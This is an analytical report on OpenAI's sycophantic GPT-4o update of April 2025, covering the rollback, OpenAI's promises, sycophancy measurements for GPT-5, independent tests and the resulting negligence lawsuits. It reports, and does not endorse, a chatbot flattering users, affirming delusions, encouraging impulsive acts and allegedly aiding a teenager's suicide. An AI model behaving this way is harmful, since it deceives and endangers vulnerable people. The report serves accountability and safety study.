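The table lists the promises in both posts, combining those that overlap, with the evidence that would show whether OpenAI had kept each one.

| Promise | Date | Evidence that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback | 29 April | A description of the new signals and their weights |
| Steer models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts | 29 April | Lower scores on the same sycophancy test over time |
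| Build more guardrails for honesty and transparency | 29 April | A list of the guardrails, with test results |
| Offer several default personalities and real-time control | 29 April | The features themselves in ChatGPT |
| Explore "democratic" feedback on default behaviour | 29 April | A public consultation and an account of its effects |
| Let more users test models before release, in some cases through an opt-in "alpha" phase | Both | Open invitations to test before a launch |
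| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and look for problems beyond sycophancy | Both | Details of new tests and measures |
| Make sycophancy evaluations part of the release process | 2 May | Sycophancy scores for each new model |
| Approve behaviour explicitly at each launch, and block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good | 2 May | Approval records, or a launch that OpenAI delayed for this reason |
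| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight | 2 May | Records of how testers' objections affected decisions |
| Better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | 2 May | Results for each principle |
| Announce even subtle updates, and explain known limitations | 2 May | The public release notes |
| Make personal advice a more meaningful part of safety work | 2 May | Safety tests based on such conversations |

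The promise to block launches over qualitative concerns is the most important, since it addresses what went wrong on 24 April. But OpenAI promised only to weigh its testers' judgments along with other evidence, not to give the testers a veto. A future executive could decide that good numbers outweigh a similarly vague complaint and launch again without clearly breaking the promise.

On 29 April, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback. Three days later, it named thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor to the sycophancy, but did not announce whether it would keep training on them. A company might reasonably keep the ratings at a lower weight or pair them with a better check. Readers could not tell which of these, if either, OpenAI had chosen.

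Outsiders can check only some of these promises without OpenAI's help. Anyone who uses ChatGPT can see the personalities and can also read the release notes, which Willison thought the most significant of the new precautions. Only people inside the company can see how much weight a tester's doubts receive. When Georgetown Law reviewed the corrective actions in July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

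### What the explanations left out

The most serious omission concerns the restored version. OpenAI told users that it had "more balanced" responses, which was probably true compared with the April update, but readers would naturally have taken this to mean that the problem was over. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates was public, so OpenAI had not hidden that the problem predated the April update. But few users would have connected a brief post on X with the model they were now using.

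OpenAI also did not say that people who tried the model came back more often, although four employees later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they did. It wrote that its A/B tests measured "usage patterns" and that these users seemed to like the model. Saying that users liked it suggests that OpenAI had simply trusted their judgment. But a rise in daily returns also served the company's commercial interests, and readers needed to know about it to judge whether those interests had influenced the decision.

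OpenAI presented the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as a lesson of the episode. It also did not mention that its executives had recently asked staff to investigate disturbing emails that users had sent in March. The company may not yet have connected those emails with this use of ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it gradually "started to put the puzzle pieces together".

Neither post mentions direct notice to the people who had used the April model. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed users that some of the answers they received had validated doubts or urged impulsive actions. A blog post reaches journalists and developers, but someone who made a decision on 26 April based on ChatGPT's enthusiastic advice might never see it. OpenAI had not promised these users a message, and whether it owed them one depends on its duties after discovering the fault.

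### Praise, criticism and the value of candour

The second explanation won over some of OpenAI's critics. Willison was "delighted" with it and compared it to a good postmortem, in which engineers explain a service outage so that others can learn from it. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wrote that OpenAI had "handled the response very well" and predicted that people would cite the postmortem as one of the best accounts of how leading developers decide to release a model. He also credited the Model Spec, because published rules give outsiders a standard for judging a company's failures.

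Alongside his praise, Lambert wrote that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had improved its tests, and had taken a risk by training on user data without sufficient controls. But he attributed the model's flattery to a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error" and rejected the view that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because users objected. He said that view was surprisingly common among respected people in the field.

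As evidence, Lambert reported that leading people who train model behaviour at several companies had told him they weren't thinking about user retention at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found that return rates were an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both reports could be accurate, since the people who shape a model's behaviour may not be the ones who judge its success. Lambert's evidence therefore counts against a deliberate plan to make ChatGPT flattering, but it doesn't show that retention had no influence on the launch.

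Others were less forgiving. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned that tuning models to please people at the expense of honesty is dangerous. The artist known as nearcyan asked OpenAI to "take more responsibility for your influence over millions of real people". Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who studies sycophancy, told Goldman that fully addressing it would require substantial changes in how developers build and train models. His criticism applies to the whole industry and implies that even a prompt and honest rollback could only be a first step.

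OpenAI's candour doesn't change whether the release was careless, but it does affect how far others should trust the company afterwards. OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, a fact that critics and potential plaintiffs might otherwise have struggled to establish. A firm concerned only with protecting itself would probably have kept quiet, so the admission is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI deserves credit only for what it disclosed, and it was much less open about the restored model, which was what affected users after the rollback.

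The 2 May explanation also raised the standard for OpenAI's later decisions about GPT-4o. OpenAI had now acknowledged in writing that sycophantic behaviour raised concerns about mental health and that many people relied on ChatGPT for personal guidance. It could no longer argue, as it could have on 24 April, that it thought of sycophancy mainly as a problem of tone and trust.

### Later repairs as evidence of negligence

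American courts limit when plaintiffs can use a company's repairs to a product after an accident as evidence of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. Plaintiffs in federal court can't use them to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has a similar rule for its own courts. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars the use of later precautions to prove negligence or culpable conduct.

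The rule exists for two reasons. First, a repair is weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since careful people also learn from accidents. A homeowner who puts up a handrail after a guest falls may have had no earlier reason to think the stairs were dangerous. Second, people may hesitate to make things safer if doing so would help someone sue them. Without the rule, a lawyer might have advised OpenAI to leave the April update running longer.

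The rule allows a plaintiff to use a later repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If OpenAI claimed that a sycophancy test had been impractical in April 2025, a plaintiff could respond with evidence that the company added one soon afterwards. California's version of the rule, section 1151, is also narrower, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to claims of strict products liability. A plaintiff in California who argued that ChatGPT was defective, without alleging carelessness, might therefore be able to use the repairs as evidence.

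The rollback, the new system prompt and any new evaluations are clearly the kind of measures these rules cover. A published admission is different, because describing a mistake doesn't make anyone safer. Federal courts have mostly held that Rule 407 doesn't cover reports and investigations after an accident, even when they lead to repairs, though some courts have ruled otherwise. The hearsay rule often excludes statements made outside court, but it generally doesn't prevent a plaintiff from using a defendant's own words against it.

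A court would therefore probably consider the 2 May post in parts. OpenAI's statements about what it had done before the launch, including that it had no sycophancy test and that testers felt something was off, are most likely to reach a jury. The list of promised improvements is closer to a remedial measure, and a judge might exclude it. The phrase "the wrong call" is harder to classify. It is an admission rather than a remedial measure, but OpenAI could argue that it is inseparable from the promised improvements, or that jurors would mistake a judgment made in hindsight for an admission of carelessness.

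This gives companies a reason to fix their products quietly, because the law protects them less reliably if they also explain in public what they did wrong, even though the explanation may be more useful to other developers and to users. OpenAI took some legal risk by publishing its account, which is a further reason to give it credit.

The date of an injury also matters, because Rule 407 applies only to measures that a defendant takes after the harm. The rollback came after any injury that the April update caused on 26 April, but before any that GPT-4o caused in July. Lawyers for someone injured in July could use both the rollback and the explanations to show what OpenAI already knew about sycophancy while it continued to offer the model.

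## GPT-4o from May 2025 to its retirement, and the models after it

The restored GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, 100 days after OpenAI confirmed the rollback. OpenAI wrote in its release notes on 29 April that it was "actively working on further improvements". The notes list only one change to GPT-4o between then and August, a revised instruction on 12 May that helped the model call its image generator.

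Those notes may be incomplete, but OpenAI's later account of its repairs is consistent with them. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the next default model, OpenAI listed only the rollback and the new system prompt as immediate measures, and acknowledged that a system prompt has less effect than post-training. OpenAI used post-training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, so the model people used in May, June and July apparently had only the weaker remedy.

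Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that during those months some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day, and it agreed with whatever they came to believe. It told a young mother in Maine that she could speak to spirits in another dimension. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. By June, at least part of OpenAI was treating the problem as a danger to people's health. That month Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk inside the company on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and colleagues told him stories afterwards about their own friends and relatives.

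### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. GPT-5 stayed the default, but subscribers could choose GPT-4o.

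OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Both reasons are understandable, and an abrupt withdrawal can itself hurt people, as the distress of Replika's users had shown years earlier. But OpenAI had just published figures showing that GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than its replacement. Far fewer people now used GPT-4o, but those who deliberately selected it probably included many of the people most attached to it, so the average risk per user may have been higher.

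In September, OpenAI announced a router, a program that decides which model answers a message. As a safeguard, OpenAI said, the router could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed later that month that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. This let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while moving some of the riskiest conversations to another model.

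It also angered the people who had campaigned for GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The posters valued habits and relationships they had formed over long use, doubted that the newer models were adequate replacements, and objected to how OpenAI made its decisions. People who post under a campaign's hashtag aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, and it isn't possible to tell from their reasons how many of them were dependent on the model in a harmful way. But some users clearly valued the same warm manner that OpenAI was trying to make safer.

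In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post.

### A friendlier ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI tightened its safeguards and promised to make ChatGPT warmer. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to detect signs of distress in conversations more accurately and calm those conversations down. In mid-October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again. He also said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. On 27 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec to discourage answers that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. By late November users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

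In the same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure it ever had and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

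The memo shows that the pressure that may have influenced the April launch continued after it. Six months after OpenAI released a model that users returned to more often but its own testers distrusted, its managers were again treating daily use as an urgent target and the safer model's cooler tone as an obstacle. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach that target.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably several hundred thousand people. The company gave low use and better replacements as its reasons, and did not mention sycophancy. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days by Wu's count, 451 of them as the default.

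OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said developers could still use the retired models through its API, which lets other software access them. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version meant to match ChatGPT's, and that the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI planned in March 2025 to release a dated copy with that month's improvements but never did, so independent researchers can no longer test the version that replaced the April update.

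### What OpenAI's own figures show

To train GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. It then compared the finished models on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke a bad answer. On this test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. The two GPT-5 scores are 64 and 72 per cent below GPT-4o's.

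OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of the fast version, using a random sample of answers to real users. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. These preliminary figures match the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds.

The A/B result matters because OpenAI's April trials had recorded only whether people liked and used the model. But OpenAI did not publish the number of answers it sampled, the margin of error or the starting rate. A 69 per cent fall could mean that sycophantic answers dropped from 10 per cent of the total to 3.1 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.31 per cent. OpenAI also gave no score for the April version, so readers cannot tell how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

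OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. If OpenAI also tested the model with the same scoring method, the test would miss any other kinds. Training on thumbs-up ratings had caused the same problem in April. A sycophancy score is a much better target than users' approval, but outsiders need to check the results with a different measure.

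OpenAI published a second set of results in October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists working with the company compared more than 1,800 answers from different models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind and measured the share of answers that met its standards.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired answers from GPT-4o to October's GPT-5 | Automated score of August's GPT-5 | Automated score of October's GPT-5 |
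|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 answers) | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of answers, so their ratings involve a good deal of judgment. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by the company's measure, yet it met the standards OpenAI applied in October in only 27 per cent of hard conversations about delusions and similar symptoms. A model can evidently become less sycophantic without learning to respond well to delusions.

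The jump to 92 per cent may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, and if it picked them because the August model had failed on them, almost any later model would look better. The clinicians' comparisons suggest a real but smaller gain.

### What independent tests found

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in October 2025 through both the ChatGPT website and the API. They wrote up results from 56 conversations, using 14 opening messages with each model on both the website and the API. The messages were about conspiracies, grandiose or paranoid beliefs, and amateur scientific theories. Another company's model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. For the website tests, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand.

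Two human assistants then graded every answer for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's figures, although the study measured more than sycophancy. The result carries more weight because the graders were outside the company.

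GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered the user more often than it disagreed. GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was in worse trouble.

Results from the API did not reliably predict how the models behaved on the website. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. The API version of GPT-5 also changed greatly. In a mid-August benchmark, it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by early October that ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update may explain much of this change. If so, the study supports the company's claim that it improved GPT-5 that autumn.

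The study by Kirgis and colleagues was small, with 14 conversations for each combination, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). It tested conversations without ChatGPT's memory and stopped each one after 20 turns, though the people who came to harm had often talked for far longer. The threefold difference it found is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was better, but not a precise estimate of how much better.

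Other outside tests had similar results. In October 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on emotional dependence found large improvements in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

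Results for later models are known mainly from a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, which Digital Trends summarized. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. This is reassuring because OpenAI had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to shape GPT-5.2's personality, and the added warmth evidently did not bring back all of GPT-4o's risks. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Digital Trends does not report the size of either difference.

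According to OpenAI's own latest figures, in the same report, its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 per cent of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. The company had also consulted more than 80 mental health experts on a new test that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as crises.

Transluce's result may not apply to most users. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only on paid plans when it released the model in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT then began moving to GPT-6 on 7 October, with one model, Sol, for most paid plans and another, Luna, for the free and cheapest plans. Outside tests of a chatbot are often published when its developer is already replacing the tested model.

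### How many people were affected

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 per cent had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

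Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose that 0.025 per cent of users, or 200,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users would flag 160,000 people correctly and about 400,000 by mistake. The measured rate would be 0.07 per cent, nearly three times the true one. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. A detector that missed most real cases could instead make the measured rate too low.

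Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had made ill, because many people with psychosis would use a popular chatbot whatever it said to them. These estimates also date from after GPT-5 had become the default, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable for the weeks around the April update.

Journalists have counted known cases instead. The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Wall Street Journal later linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 to long ChatGPT conversations, although some of the cases involved models other than GPT-4o.

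These counts can't establish causation because they contain no comparison. If one person in 10,000 (another invented figure) has a first psychotic episode each year, 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have been talking to it at the time. People who are becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot because they sleep badly and have stopped seeing friends, so heavy use can be an early symptom. Journalists look for conversations that went wrong, so they rarely hear from someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor.

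The same weaknesses mean that a count of 50 doesn't show the harm was rare. Most people who have such a crisis never speak to a reporter, and their families may not know what was in their chats. Individual transcripts can be stronger evidence than the total. If a chatbot introduces a delusion, argues against the user's doubts and discourages them from confiding in anyone, it is reasonable to suspect that the chatbot contributed to the crisis, even though nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

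OpenAI is in a much better position than reporters to investigate whether a particular version of the model caused harm. During A/B tests it gives different versions to similar groups of users, and it knows when each version reached everyone else. It could run its later detectors over whatever conversations it still holds from spring 2025 and check whether signs of delusion became more common with the March or April version. The results would be imprecise for very rare harms, but they would help show causation, which case counts can't do. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

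### The promises of 2 May

OpenAI has kept its promises about testing better than its promises about openness. The table covers the commitments in its second explanation. "Unknown" means that any evidence is inside the company.

| Promise | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept for GPT-5 | Scores in the system card of August 2025 |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | A direct measure of sycophancy in GPT-5's A/B tests, and new tests for delusions and emotional reliance |
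| Make personal advice part of safety work | Kept | Work with more than 170 clinicians, and standard tests for future models |
| Better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly kept | Published results for sycophancy and mental health, which cover only some of its principles |
| Block launches over behaviour, even when A/B tests look good | Unknown | No announcement in the release notes of a launch delayed over sycophancy or personality |
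| Give hands-on testers more weight | Unknown | No public record of their objections or of the results |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Unknown | No invitation in the model release notes |
| Announce even subtle updates | Partly kept | Many small changes announced, with gaps |
| Explain known limitations with each update | Mostly not kept | Limitations listed for two releases in June 2025, but not for later updates to the default model's style |

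The promise to block launches is still the hardest to judge. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week of releasing it, which shows better monitoring but not a stricter launch decision. A firm also has little reason to publicize a decision to hold a model back. The "alpha" phase should have been easier to see, because OpenAI would have had to invite people to join. Its notes contain no invitation, which suggests that it did not run the phase for ChatGPT's main models, although it had promised to do so only "in some cases".

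OpenAI's announcements of updates improved. In January 2026 it told users that it had made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational, the kind of change it had barely described in April 2025. But its model release notes have no entry for the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5, which OpenAI used as its baseline in October, though the company may have announced that version elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced one model's thinking time on 10 January, partly by accident.

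A release in March 2026 shows why OpenAI's neglected promise to disclose known limitations matters. On 3 March OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant, a new version of its default model, and listed no known faults. On 16 March it released an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases encourage people to keep chatting, and testers had noticed that the April 2025 model was also too eager to continue the conversation. OpenAI may have discovered the problem only after the release. If it already knew, this was the sort of limitation it had promised to disclose.

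### Slow repair or a hard problem

OpenAI's best excuse for the 100 days before GPT-5 is that it could not train away sycophancy until it had a way to measure it. Its staff had to finish a sycophancy test, find a way to use the scores in training, and avoid rushing out a second bad update. Emotional dependence was even harder, and in August the company was still consulting clinicians about how to define it.

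The excuse holds only until OpenAI had a working sycophancy test, and OpenAI has not said when that was. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, about one every ten weeks, so it usually retrained the model in less time than it left the restored version in place. If the test was ready in June, OpenAI could have tried to repair the model people were already using instead of making them wait for GPT-5. Waiting was sensible if the test was ready only in late July.

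Users' attachment also can't explain why OpenAI waited until August to remove GPT-4o. In May the loudest complaints were that ChatGPT flattered people too much, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o began only after OpenAI removed it. The delay probably made the later withdrawal harder, because it gave people another three months to grow attached to the model.

Some measures needed no retraining. By October 2025 ChatGPT encouraged people to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI was searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The router may have had to wait for GPT-5, since it needed a safer model to send people to. But OpenAI did not need GPT-5 to remind people to take breaks, or to tell them plainly that the restored model still tended to flatter.

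After August, users' attachment to GPT-4o is a better explanation. OpenAI had some reason to give subscribers time to adjust, and routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o was a sensible compromise. It is harder to see why the transition had to last six months, or why OpenAI restored the model in August before the router was in place. Commercial pressure may be part of the reason, since the people asking for GPT-4o were paying customers.

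Sycophancy is difficult to eliminate. GPT-5 still flattered its users in almost every turn of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically not to. But reducing sycophancy turned out to be much easier. OpenAI reports that it achieved most of the reduction in a single new model by adding a reward signal for the behaviour it wanted, a standard technique it already used for other purposes. The difficulty of the problem therefore better explains why some sycophancy remained in August 2025 than why users had to wait until then for a substantial improvement.

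## The negligence claims in court, August 2025 to December 2026

As of the end of November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent over GPT-4o. Bereaved families, former users and several states have sued, and most of their claims concern the model's launch in May 2024, the rules OpenAI gave it, and the company's decision to keep offering it. The April 2025 update is less central to these cases than its notoriety suggests, because the best-documented injuries happened before its release or after its withdrawal.

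### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Reuters' *OpenAI, Altman sued over ChatGPT's role in California teen's suicide* (2025) dates his death to 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the April update. Two of the seven counts in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) are for negligence, one over ChatGPT's design and one over the lack of warnings. Two more cover the same two issues under strict product liability.

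The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson, sets out the allegations. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by late autumn. His parents allege that it later discussed methods with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They quote from his chats, but the complaint presents one side's selection of the evidence, which no court has tested.

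The Raines blame Adam's death partly on two changes to OpenAI's rules. In guidelines dating from 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." On 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec, in which it told the assistant to let people in distress feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm out of the list of disallowed content and into a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines allege that Adam's use grew after this change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

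The rules quoted in the complaint are less damning than the Raines' account of them. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which doesn't clearly cover a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless. Both later versions required ChatGPT to offer crisis resources, and the February one also prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Refusing to talk to a suicidal person can be dangerous too, so a careful company might have made the same change. Adam's use grew after the February revision, but the growth may have had other causes.

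The criticism of OpenAI's testing is stronger. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single messages, but 73.5 per cent in later tests with conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. If OpenAI relied on single-message tests before the launch, it failed to test the model the way people like Adam used it. It left a similar gap a year later, when it had no sycophancy test for the April 2025 update. But the Raines infer from the GPT-5 System Card how OpenAI first tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the weakness "over time", so it isn't clear how much the company knew by April 2025.

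Edelson amended the complaint in October 2025. *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amendment, describes it as changing the theory of the case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The amended complaint keeps both negligence counts, which is prudent because a jury might believe that OpenAI took too little care but not that it deliberately removed protections to keep people talking.

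### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits over GPT-4o. Relatives brought four of them over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say ChatGPT caused their delusions. Brooks is the Toronto recruiter who believed he had found a formula that could break the internet.

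All seven lawsuits allege negligent design and negligent failure to warn. The four over deaths also allege negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as a lack of care. For that claim, they rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That law may be hard to apply here because it requires deliberate conduct and OpenAI's staff didn't write the messages.

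The lawyers soon asked for one judge to handle these cases together with Raine. Their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), describes design features common to the cases: memory, humanlike mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Every case therefore alleges sycophancy as part of the defect, but as a feature of GPT-4o in general. The petitioners told the court that all the cases involved "the same version of that product", although OpenAI had updated GPT-4o repeatedly between its launch and the injuries.

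OpenAI supported the petition, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for 12 cases, which became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff must still prove their own injury and its cause. Murphy did not consider whether OpenAI had been careless.

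### Michael Lines and the April apology

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in the summer of 2026. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that for much of March 2025 GPT-4o endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that he was deluded, it allegedly told him that doubt was part of the journey. They say it then spoke to him as Jesus and encouraged him on 28 March as he took an overdose. He survived after almost two weeks in hospital.

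Lines's lawyers treat OpenAI's post of 29 April 2025 as an admission. They quote its statement that OpenAI "did not fully account for" how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that GPT-4o therefore became "overly supportive but disingenuous". They say this proves the company "knew exactly what it was doing".

The quotation doesn't support that claim well. OpenAI was describing the April update, which it released almost four weeks after Lines's overdose. Failing to account for something also sounds like carelessness, so the passage is better evidence for the negligence counts than for the allegation that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o manipulative.

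Lines's chats may still be useful evidence about GPT-4o's history. OpenAI dates the March version to 27 March, the day before the overdose, so he must have had most of the conversations in the complaint with an earlier version. If the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o was already endorsing grandiose delusions before either of the spring updates. That fits the puzzling emails Altman received in March and makes it harder for OpenAI to present the problem as a brief mistake in April.

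The lawyers also allege that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence when ChatGPT discussed Lines's nerve pain and medication in April 2025. Part of this claim relies on a California statute about AI systems that imply they hold a health care licence. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it the previous spring.

### When the injuries happened

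Other suits concern harm after the rollback. Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of Alice Carrier in July 2025, and Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same two negligence counts as Raine. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him.

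In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that GPT-4o had deepened the delusions of a former partner who stalked her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces her allegations that OpenAI's safety system deactivated his account in August 2025, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company failed to act on her report that November. Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families have also sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's use of ChatGPT.

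The table compares the dates with the update's time in use, from 24 April until OpenAI finished the rollback on 29 April.

| Case | Alleged injury | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Overdose | 28 March 2025 | 27 days before the release |
| Raine | Death | 11 April 2025 | 13 days before |
| Florida State University | Shooting | 17 April 2025 | 7 days before |
| Carrier | Death | July 2025 | About two months or more after the rollback |
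| Soelberg and Adams | Killing and suicide | August 2025 | More than three months after |
| Doe | Stalking and threats | August 2025 to January 2026 | More than three months after |

The April update can't have caused the injuries in the first three rows. It could have contributed to later ones only indirectly, for example if someone formed a delusion during those few days and the restored version reinforced it. The November petition dates the harms to its seven new plaintiffs only to "in or after April 2025", so it doesn't show whether the update contributed to them.

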